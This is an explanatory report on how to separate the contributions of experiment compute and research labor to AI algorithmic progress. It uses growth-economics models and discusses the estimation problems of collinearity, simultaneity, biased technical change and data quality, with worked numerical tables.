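# Separating the contributions of compute and labor to AI algorithmic progress

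## What are experiment compute and research labor, and how do they produce progress?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is any improvement in methods or data that lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less training computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 from the model's release in 2019 to 2026. Some of the gains came from simple changes, such as removing duplicated text from the web pages used for training and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

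AI labs produce algorithmic progress with two main inputs, research labor and experiment compute. Research labor is the work that people, and increasingly AI systems, do to find better algorithms. Experiment compute is the computation used to test whether their ideas work. Both inputs grew together in the past, so the historical record shows only their combined effect. In the future, only one might grow, for example if a lab gained many AI researchers but no new chips. The pace of progress would then depend on how much that input could achieve without more of the other.

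### How a lab improves an algorithm

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four steps: generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that sparse attention, which skips many of the comparisons a language model makes between words, would reduce quality only slightly. Someone has to write code that implements the idea. Chips then train one small model with the change and another without it. People compare the two results, decide whether the difference is real or comes from a bug, and either drop the idea or try it on a larger model.

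The coding can be slow. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and one had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. The researchers described forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and said coding and debugging were what took up their time, even for senior people. Coding agents have since taken on much of that work.

Both people and chips contribute to designing and running experiments. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty tasks at frontier labs, has a category for running things that includes work people do, such as watching training runs for faults and keeping large clusters healthy. Labs already use chips at the design stage too, when they run models to generate data for their experiments.

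### Experiment, training and inference compute

Labs use chips for several purposes, and the word "compute" covers all of them. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a released model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas. Inference compute goes into running trained models, mostly to answer customers' queries, though labs can also use the models as research assistants.

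Final training runs are the best known of these uses, but they take a fairly small share of spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs made up 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the much smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest includes experiments, synthetic data generation, and training models that are never released. The percentages measure spending, and a dollar spent on experiments may buy less computation than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failed job.

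Training compute and experiment compute can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, judged that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. Inference also uses chips that could otherwise go to training or experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after using the larger share for research and development in 2024.

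Labels for compute can be misleading. Press reports of OpenAI's 2024 accounts listed $3 billion for "training" compute and a smaller sum for "research" compute, which appears to reverse the pattern above. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two, so Epoch AI added them together. Researchers also define "compute" differently. In Tadepalli's model, it means only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and the model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues write E for experiment compute and K for the inference compute used in research. Below, K always means experiment compute.

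### From research effort to progress

Most work on this question borrows an equation from the economics of growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it to explain the productivity of whole economies. Applied to AI it reads:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same capability needs half the training compute, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, a single quantity that combines all labor and experiment compute. θ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency on the left and θ·A^(−β)·R^λ on the right.

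The parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is above zero, each improvement lowers the growth rate that a given amount of effort can sustain. For example, a lab can remove the duplicated text from its data only once, and the next gain of that size will take more work. λ measures how well research can be done in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed, because some of the extra teams duplicate what others are doing, which economists call "stepping on toes".

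Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. If a lab doubles its research effort, efficiency at first grows about 52% faster, since 2^0.6 is about 1.52. As efficiency rises, the remaining ideas become harder to find, and the growth rate falls back to its original level once A has risen by a factor of about 2.8, or 1.5 doublings. Researchers call the ratio λ/β, here 1.5, the return to research and write it as r. It is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that one doubling of research effort eventually yields.

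A second way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This works only if both rates are steady. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a rough calculation in which effort and efficiency each triple every year, which makes r equal to 1.

Some papers, including *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), write φ for 1−β. Ideas become harder to find when φ is below 1, or equivalently when β is above zero.

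### Combining chips and people

The law of motion leaves open how K and L make up R. Folding them into one number is already an assumption. It means, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, that every input interacts with the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. Most models then use a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The parameter ρ equals (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

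Suppose two labs start out alike, each with one researcher and one cluster of chips. One lab hires a second researcher, who has to share the cluster. The other buys a second cluster for its only researcher. If σ is 0, researchers and clusters are useful only in a fixed ratio, here one to one, so the new researcher has nothing to run ideas on, the new cluster sits idle, and neither lab gains anything. If σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and when they carry equal weight, each lab gains half of what it would have gained by doubling both. Real labs fall somewhere in between. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ·L^(1−γ).

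Whitfill and Wu explain why labor might or might not substitute for compute. More labor could save compute, since researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, pick the promising ones and try them at small scale. But an idea may eventually need a large, expensive test, however much thought went into it.

The difference is small while the two inputs stay roughly in balance. The table gives research effort, calculated from the formula, when compute stays at 1, labor starts at 1, and γ is 0.5.

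| Research labor | σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

Doubling the staff gives nearly the same result in every column. With a hundred times the labor, the results range from 2 to 30.

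The limits in the bottom row follow from the formula. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, leaving only the compute term. With K = 1, the limit is γ^(1/ρ), which for γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2 is 0.5^(−5), or 32. The approach to this limit is slow, and a millionfold increase in labor reaches only about 24.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that small changes in ρ can move this ceiling a lot. Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and these imply ceilings from about 2 to about 100. A common figure for American manufacturing, −0.4, gives about 6. The essay questions whether these estimates apply to AI, because they mostly come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a forecast about unlimited AI labor extrapolates them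 across many powers of ten. It also calls a ceiling below 10 implausible, given how much a lab could do with abundant talent, and so offers a guess that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. This guess rests on intuition about the ceiling rather than measurement, and the essay grants that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

The ceiling applies to research effort, so Forethought's reading of it as a limit on the speed of progress holds only if λ is 1. If λ is 0.6, thirty-two times the effort makes progress only eight times as fast, even before ideas become harder to find. The ceiling also depends heavily on γ. Setting both inputs to 1 at the start is a choice of units, and γ then measures how scarce compute already is. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 3,125 when γ is 0.2, 32 when γ is 0.5, and about 3 when γ is 0.8.

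### Output elasticity, substitution and the return to research

People who argue over whether "compute is the bottleneck" can mean three different quantities.

An input's output elasticity is the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1% from its current level and the other stays fixed. In the CES function, it equals γ for compute and 1−γ for labor at the starting point, where both inputs are 1. A lab where compute's elasticity is 0.7 would gain more from 10% more chips than from 10% more staff.

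The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how those values change as the mix of compute and labor changes. In the table's second column, each input starts with an elasticity of 0.5. After labor grows a hundredfold with compute fixed, labor's elasticity falls to about 0.28 and compute's rises to about 0.72. Under Cobb-Douglas, both would stay at 0.5. So a lab might know exactly how much another researcher would add now without knowing how much the millionth would add.

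The return to research, r, describes how much progress research effort produces once compute and labor have been combined into that effort. It could be low even if labor replaced compute perfectly, because good ideas might be running out, and it could be high even in a lab where researchers spend half the day waiting for chips.

The return to research effort, r, is separate from the weights of compute and labor in that effort, but estimates of r depend on those weights. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use growth rates equivalent to compute rising about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Those rates imply an r of about 0.85 if effort depends only on compute and about 1.3 if it depends only on labor. With a Cobb-Douglas function and an output elasticity of two thirds for compute, r is just under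 1. That is the return when both inputs grow. If only labor grows, each doubling of it raises effort by only a third of a doubling, so the return on labor is roughly 0.3.

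## Why can the historical trend not separate them?

An AI lab's history gives the growth rates of its experiment compute, its staff and the efficiency of its algorithms. These rates narrow down the return to research, but they don't show how much of the progress came from compute and how much from labor. One difficulty is that compute and staff grew at the same time. Other difficulties would remain even with much longer records, because labs choose how many chips to buy and how many people to hire, and because technology keeps changing what chips and people can do.

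### One equation with two unknowns

Under the law of motion, efficiency grows at a steady rate only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). If gR and gA are the growth rates of R and A, this means λ·gR = β·gA, so r = λ/β = gA/gR.

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so gR has to come from the growth of compute and labor:

gR = εK·gK + (1−εK)·gL

Here εK is compute's output elasticity and 1−εK is labor's. Making the two sum to 1 costs nothing, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, because research effort is an index without natural units and λ absorbs any gains or losses from scale. Substituting for gR gives:

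r = gA / (εK·gK + (1−εK)·gL)

The growth rates come from data, so the equation has two unknowns, r and εK. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, in natural logarithms, are 1.1 a year for gA, 1.3 for gK and 0.85 for gL. These rates are based on OpenAI's compute spending and staff counts from 2022 to 2025 and on general estimates of progress in language models. The table extends the earlier calculation to more values of εK. Its last two columns show how many doublings of efficiency would eventually result from doubling one input alone, if both elasticities stayed constant.

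| Compute's elasticity, εK | Return to research, r | Return to labor alone | Return to compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

Every row fits the history exactly. From top to bottom, r falls by only a third, but the return to labor alone falls from 1.29 to zero. If the lab's supply of chips stopped growing while its staff kept growing at the old rate, efficiency would keep tripling every year in the top row. With εK at 0.5, progress would eventually slow to about 1.5-fold a year, and in the bottom row it would slow toward zero.

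Knowing r from another source would in principle determine εK, since the equation then gives εK = (gA/r − gL)/(gK − gL). But the denominator, the gap between the growth of compute and the growth of staff, is only 0.45, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. If r were exactly 1, εK would be 0.56 with efficiency rising threefold a year, but 0.33 if it rose 2.7-fold and 0.78 if it rose 3.3-fold. Most researchers therefore take εK from how labs divide their spending and then solve for r.

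When both inputs grow at the same rate, εK drops out of the equation. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that compute and staff both triple every year, so they could set r at 1 in their rough calculation without knowing the spending shares. Their estimate of the joint return can help predict what happens if labs keep expanding both inputs together, but the same data are consistent with all of the progress coming from compute or all of it coming from staff.

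This convenient case may already be ending. Cunningham and colleagues also count the inference compute that runs AI research assistants as an input, and they cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They left this growth out because inference was probably still a small share of research spending and their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024. If the elasticity of inference compute were as high as 0.1, growth at that pace would raise gR from 1.1 to about 1.9 a year, and the same division would give an r of 0.58 instead of 1. The division would also be unreliable by then because it assumes steady growth.

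### Estimates from year-by-year data

Average growth rates discard the ups and downs within a period, which might contain more information. Erdil and colleagues' survey compares four ways of estimating the law of motion. It recommends the simplest, dividing the growth rates as above, only for rough calculations. Linear regression relates the growth rate in each period to the level of efficiency and the amount of research input, which requires frequent measurements and an efficiency series that never falls. Maximum likelihood adds an explicit model of the randomness in research and finds the parameters that make the observed record most probable. It performs best with plenty of data and a correct model of the randomness. Bayesian methods start from a range of plausible values and narrow it using the evidence, so they can work with even a single observation.

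The law of motion has three parameters, θ, λ and β, and a simple noise term adds a fourth, so estimating it requires at least four data points, according to the survey. Splitting research effort into compute and labor with a CES function adds γ and ρ, which raises the minimum to six. Annual data since ChatGPT's release would provide fewer than six points, even if someone had measured algorithmic efficiency separately in each year.

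Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has much better records. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency and a daily count of the tests that its developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests 23%, so dividing the rates gives an r of 2.4. Maximum likelihood gives 0.82, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the rates fails here because growth was not steady. With the survey's fitted values of λ (0.39) and β (0.48), the law of motion implies that a growth rate of 55% would shrink by about 17% a year. Ho and Whitfill's calculation for language models also assumes steady progress, so it could contain a similar error.

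Even the better Stockfish estimate does not separate compute from labor. It uses the number of tests, which roughly measures experiment compute, and omits the programmers' time. If programmers worked more in the years when they ran more tests, the estimate includes some of the programmers' contribution in the effect of the tests.

For four other fields, the survey has the opposite gap, because it measures research input by the number of people publishing papers and leaves out compute. In the Bayesian method, the prior 90% interval for r runs from 0.03 to 37.5, and a single growth figure for computer vision narrows it to between 0.8 and 2.4. But this estimate of r is the return to the number of authors alone. If compute in the field grew faster than the number of authors, the return to the two inputs combined would be lower.

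### Collinearity

Suppose, then, that someone did have separate yearly series for compute and labor. If research effort is a Cobb-Douglas combination of the two, the regression would be:

ln gA = ln θ − β·ln A + λεK·ln K + λ(1−εK)·ln L + error

Historical data can separate the effects of compute and labor only if the two sometimes move differently. When A, K and L all grow at constant rates, their logarithms are straight lines over time and the left-hand side does not change. Any values of β, λ and εK that satisfy the earlier equation then fit equally well. Economists call this perfect collinearity.

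Real data are never perfectly collinear, but small departures from collinearity help less than one might expect. In the table below, compute grows at a constant rate. Staff also grows at a constant rate in one version, while in the other, hiring is about 10% ahead of its trend after one year and 10% behind it after two.

| Year | ln K | ln L, steady hiring | ln L, uneven hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
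| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The variance inflation factor, 1/(1−R²), is the usual measure of how much correlation between explanatory variables increases the variance of an estimated coefficient. Here R² is the fraction of the variation in one explanatory variable that the others account for, and is unrelated to research effort. R² is 1 with steady hiring, which makes the factor infinite, and 0.995 with uneven hiring, which makes it about 190. In the second case, the variance of the estimated coefficient is 190 times what it would be if compute and staff were uncorrelated, and its standard error is 14 times as large. A standard error that would have been 0.05 becomes 0.7, even though the elasticity can only lie between 0 and 1. The regression also contains ln A, which follows much the same trend and makes the problem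 worse.

An analyst would need about 190 times as many observations of the same kind to offset this. Monthly figures would provide more observations, but they would help only if compute and staff fluctuated separately from month to month and algorithms responded quickly enough for the effect to show.

Erdil and colleagues found the same problem in data on American productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so by their rule of thumb the 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. Assuming that more research does speed up progress, they could estimate the ratio r fairly well, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. But they could not estimate λ and β separately, or even statistically rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. AI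 labs have only a few years of records, compared with the 67 years used here.

### Why substitution is harder still

The elasticity of substitution, σ, leaves an even fainter trace in the data than εK does. Kmenta (1967), in *On Estimation of the CES Production Function*, derived an approximation that separates the two. In the notation used here it reads:

ln R ≈ γ·ln K + (1−γ)·ln L + ½·ρ·γ(1−γ)·(ln K/L)²

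The first two terms are the Cobb-Douglas function. Only the last term depends on how easily compute and labor substitute for each other. Because it contains the square of the log of K/L, it is tiny when compute and labor stay near their starting proportions, and it vanishes if they grow at the same rate. (Kmenta defines ρ with the opposite sign, so the last term is negative in the original paper.)

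The economist Richard Nelson used this to argue that σ hardly mattered for the study of growth. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, worked through Nelson's example. From 1947 to 1960, American capital grew about 3% a year faster than the labor force. If labor's share of output was two thirds, changing σ from 1 to 0.5 would have lowered predicted growth by a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nerlove replied that σ could matter much more over long periods, or when capital grows far faster than labor.

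AI labs are closer to the situation Nerlove had in mind. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, compute per researcher grows by 0.45 a year in logarithms, fifteen times the gap in Nelson's example. Even so, the effect is small. Take γ = 0.67 and compare σ = 1 with σ = 0.71, for which ρ is about −0.41. After three years ln K/L has risen by 1.35, and the last term is:

½ × (−0.41) × 0.67 × 0.33 × 1.35² ≈ −0.08

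The two values of σ therefore imply levels of research effort that differ by about 8% after three years in which effort grew roughly 30-fold. A 13% error in the lab's experiment compute would produce the same gap.

The usable difference is smaller than 8% because γ is also unknown. A Cobb-Douglas function with γ = 0.61 instead of 0.67 stays within about 2% of the σ = 0.71 curve for all three years. To tell the two curves apart, a researcher would have to detect a slight bend in a quantity that nobody observes directly, inferring it from its effect on algorithmic efficiency, which is itself an estimate.

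Kmenta ran into this difficulty with the American economy. Using data for 1947 to 1960, he fixed γ at a value from earlier work to avoid collinearity, and estimated σ at 0.67. Two standard errors either way cover values from about 0.4 to 1.6, and he could not reject the Cobb-Douglas case. Other economists of the period had more data, but Nerlove's survey found that small changes in the years or definitions they used led to drastically different estimates of σ.

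Kmenta also checked the approximation against the exact formula. When σ is 0.5 and one input is twice the other, the error is at most 0.3%. When one input is ten times the other, the approximation understates output by 6% to 12%, and for values of σ close to zero it fails completely. It is accurate enough for the recent history of AI labs, in which compute per researcher rose about fourfold over three years, but it would be useless for a future lab with a million AI researchers and the same chips.

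### Labs choose their inputs

Collinearity makes estimates imprecise, which enough independent variation would fix, but simultaneity makes them wrong on average no matter how long the record is. Economists trace the simultaneity problem to Marschak and Andrews's *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* (1944). A firm chooses how much labor and capital to use based partly on how productive it expects to be, and it knows things about its productivity that an outside economist cannot see.

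Regression works well if a firm chooses its inputs before it learns anything about the unmeasured influences on its output, roughly as a farmer sows before knowing the weather. Nerlove thought this assumption was implausible for most firms outside agriculture, and it is especially doubtful for AI labs. When researchers see early signs that a new training method works, the lab has a reason to buy chips and hire people to develop it. Investors who hear about a successful model fund both. Compute, staff and algorithmic progress then rise together, partly because the field was already promising.

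Suppose that 1% more research effort speeds up progress by 0.5%. Suppose also that labs expand their effort by 1% whenever better prospects would by themselves speed up progress by 1%, and that these decisions account for half the variation in effort. A regression of progress on effort would then give an estimate of 1%, twice the true effect. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. If labs instead spend more when progress stalls, the regression can underestimate the effect.

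The estimated split between compute and labor also tends to be biased toward whichever input a lab can adjust faster. If a lab can rent chips within weeks of a promising result but takes months to hire, its compute will follow its private expectations more closely than its staff numbers do. The regression will then tend to overstate compute's contribution by including progress that came from the promising result. If the lab must instead order chips a year ahead but can move staff between projects overnight, the regression will tend to overstate labor's contribution.

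The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that changes the inputs and affects progress only through them. An accident at a chip factory might qualify, if it cut labs' compute without changing what their researchers knew or which ideas they worked on. Separating two inputs requires at least two instruments, such as one that shifts the supply of chips and one that shifts hiring. Erdil and colleagues looked for just one instrument for Stockfish and could not find any with enough data and a convincing argument that it was valid. They warn that correcting for simultaneity could overturn their finding that testing speeds up Stockfish's progress.

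Economists who study manufacturing use another approach, inferring what a firm knows about its own productivity from what it buys. *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* lists the main versions, including those of Olley and Pakes, Levinsohn and Petrin, and Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer. A firm that knows it is unusually productive will invest more or buy more materials, so economists can use those purchases as a proxy for productivity they can't observe. For this to work, purchases must rise reliably with hidden productivity, and the economist must know which inputs the firm can adjust quickly. The method also needs data on many firms, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, and they publish little about their purchases.

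A third option is to add an assumption that makes the model solvable. Kmenta showed that the Marschak-Andrews model has too many unknowns to solve without restrictions, and made it solvable by assuming that the unexplained part of output is unrelated to firms' mistakes in choosing labor and capital. Nerlove objected that the factors a model omits from production are likely to influence those choices too. In an AI lab, a breakthrough missing from the data could easily change output, hiring and chip purchases at once.

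### Technology changes what each input can do

The last problem would remain even if labs chose their inputs at random. New tools can make one input more productive without affecting the other. Coding agents let a researcher try more ideas in a day, while better scheduling software gets more experiments out of the same chips. Economists call this input-specific, or biased, technical change. To include it, the CES function needs two more terms, BK for the productivity of compute and BL for that of labor:

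R = [γ(BK·K)^ρ + (1−γ)(BL·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that an analyst cannot identify both σ and the path of BK and BL from the data without restricting them. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* summarizes the result as showing that a time series of output, inputs and marginal products is not enough to identify σ. A marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of an input, so the result holds even if the analyst knows εK exactly at every date.

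Different values of σ can fit the same historical trend. In a simple example, a lab starts with one unit each of compute, labor and research effort, and compute's elasticity is 0.5. Three years later, it has four units of compute and the same staff, research effort has risen to 4, and compute's elasticity is unchanged. One explanation is that σ is 1 and general improvements have made both inputs twice as productive. Four times the compute then doubles effort, since 4^0.5 is 2, and the improvements double it again. Another explanation is that σ is 0.5, chips are no more productive than before, and each researcher has become four times as productive. Effective compute and effective labor are then both 4, so effort is also 4, and the elasticity is unchanged because the two inputs remain in balance.

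Both explanations match every measurement. But if the lab added AI workers until it had a hundred times the labor, with the same chips and no further change in technology, research effort would rise tenfold under the first explanation and only double under the second.

The numbers in the example are not far from those of real labs. Compute per researcher rose nearly fourfold in three years, according to Ho and Whitfill's figures, and coding agents arrived during or soon after that period. Anthropic engineers who answered a company survey reported that the company's AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but a smaller gain would still make σ harder to estimate.

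The oldest way to avoid the result is to restrict the technical change, for example by assuming that BK and BL grow at the same rate or that each grows at its own constant rate. The answer then depends on the assumption. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) showed that choosing the wrong form of technical change can substantially bias the estimate of σ. A constant rate looks particularly doubtful for AI research, where coding tools went from marginal to central within about two years.

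*Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It tests estimation methods on artificial data, where the true σ is known, and finds conditions under which they can recover both σ and the bias. The best results come from estimating the production function together with the equations for how firms choose their inputs, after expressing every variable relative to a common baseline. This is consistent with the 1978 theorem, because the extra equations and the assumed form of technical change supply the restrictions the theorem requires. To use the method on AI labs, an analyst would need input prices as well as quantities, and would have to assume that labs choose the cheapest mix of chips and people for the research they want to do.

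*Micro Data and Macro Technology* points to prices as another source of evidence. If the price of one input changes for reasons unrelated to biased technical change, firms' responses show how readily they substitute one input for another. For AI labs, the obvious price to use is that of compute relative to researchers' pay. A change in this relative price would not qualify if it happened because new research tools made chips more useful and labs bought more of them.

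Demirer (2025) tries to handle simultaneity and biased technical change together. It extends the Olley-Pakes approach to let firms differ in labor productivity as well as overall productivity, and combines it with the conditions for choosing inputs at least cost. In manufacturing data from the United States and four developing countries, ignoring differences in labor productivity overstated the importance of capital. An analyst who left coding agents out of an AI lab's history might similarly overstate the importance of compute, but correcting the error with Demirer's method would require records from far more labs than exist at the frontier.

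## How well are the inputs and the progress measured?

The calculations so far used rough estimates of the growth rates of compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency. Staff counts include people who do no research, spending on chips covers far more than experiments, and published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

### Research labor

The main public record of research labor is each company's total headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Whitfill and Wu found similar growth at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024.

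These totals include sales, legal and operations staff. This doesn't distort the growth rate if researchers stay a constant fraction of the company, but a lab that starts selling products has reasons to hire faster outside research. If a lab grows from 500 people to 1,150 in a year while the research share falls from 60% to 50%, total staff rises 2.3-fold, the rate Ho and Whitfill used, but research staff rises only 1.9-fold. Using research staff instead would raise the return to research, r, from 0.96 to 1.01 if the output elasticity of compute is two thirds, and from 1.29 to 1.69 if progress depends on labor alone.

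A headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as the inventor of a major method. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately. Until labs do, the daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* could show how hiring is split between research and other work, although it lists vacancies rather than staff.

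The labs' headcounts don't include people who do research work for outside data suppliers. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that better training data may account for most of the recent gains in efficiency. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Staff counts also leave out AI agents, whose work is growing much faster than the human staff. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the period before October 2026. A staff count is therefore a poor measure of research labor for 2026, though it may be a fair one for 2023.

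### Chips and spending on compute

Worldwide chip sales are one measure of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is a logarithmic rate of 0.92, barely above Ho and Whitfill's 0.85 for staff. If experiment compute grew at this pace, its effect would be almost impossible to distinguish from that of labor.

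Estimates of compute growth also depend on the unit of measurement. In the year to November 2026, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold by the usual measure, arithmetic speed, but capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The second measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. An analyst therefore has to know what kind of experiments a lab runs to measure how fast its compute has grown.

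Estimates for individual labs require more guesswork. OpenAI has disclosed the electric power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold that year, with some delay for installation. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, because Google does not reveal how it divides chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. An error by a factor of 2.5 at one end of a two-year series would change the estimated annual growth by a factor of nearly 1.6.

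Spending figures are more recent. In November 2026, Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year, whereas Ho and Whitfill's figure, from earlier data, was 3.7-fold. Using the newer rate narrows the gap between compute growth and staff growth from 0.45 to 0.25 in logarithms, which makes any estimate of compute's elasticity based on that gap almost twice as sensitive to error.

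These totals differ from experiment compute because they include the cost of serving customers and are measured in dollars, while the model uses quantities. Suppose a lab's spending triples in a year while the share for research falls from 60% to 50%. Research spending then rises 2.5-fold. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, research compute rises 3.5-fold. The two errors nearly cancel in this example, but nobody outside the labs can check whether they do in practice. Cunningham and colleagues note that no standard price index fits AI research, since the price of compute falls rapidly and wages do not.

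### How labs divide their research compute

Josh You estimated in 2025 that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Denain and Wu published similar figures in March 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite You's estimate and similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers published their own figures.

Final runs use a small share of a lab's research compute, so changes in that share have little effect on the growth of the remainder. If final runs fell from 20% of research compute to 10% in a year, the remainder would grow only 12.5% faster than the total. If the remainder is mostly experiments, an analyst who lacks yearly data on final runs can use the growth of all research compute to estimate the growth of experiment compute without much error.

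It is doubtful that experiments have stayed a constant share of research compute, since research compute also includes generating synthetic data and training unreleased models, and no lab has published how these shares changed over time. If experiments fell from 60% of research compute to 40% while the total tripled, experiment compute would only double.

Labs have begun to release a little more data. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular measures of how the company allocates compute and how much of its research is done by AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the first figures cover the week of July 13–20, when AI-driven research and development used about 12% of research compute and safety work used about 6%. Growth rates can't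 be calculated from a single week, and the figures don't show how much of the compute went to testing new algorithms.

Missing data on research compute can change conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit AI evaluator METR examined internal evidence and estimated that the company's research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli replies in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company with more productive researchers would want to give them more chips, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to below 50%. This revision depends on an argument about Anthropic's incentives rather than a published record of its research compute. Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed from the public version, saying it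 could help competitors. METR itself found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Two ways to measure progress

For years, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues that covers pre-training (training before fine-tuning) from 2012 to 2023. In February 2026, Ho gave a new best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows how the return to research varies across that range, assuming Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for the inputs and an elasticity of 0.67 for compute.

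| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research, r | Return to labor alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.12 |

By comparison, changing compute's elasticity from 0 to 1 lowered r only from 1.29 to 0.85. So r depends much more on the rate of progress than on the split between the inputs.

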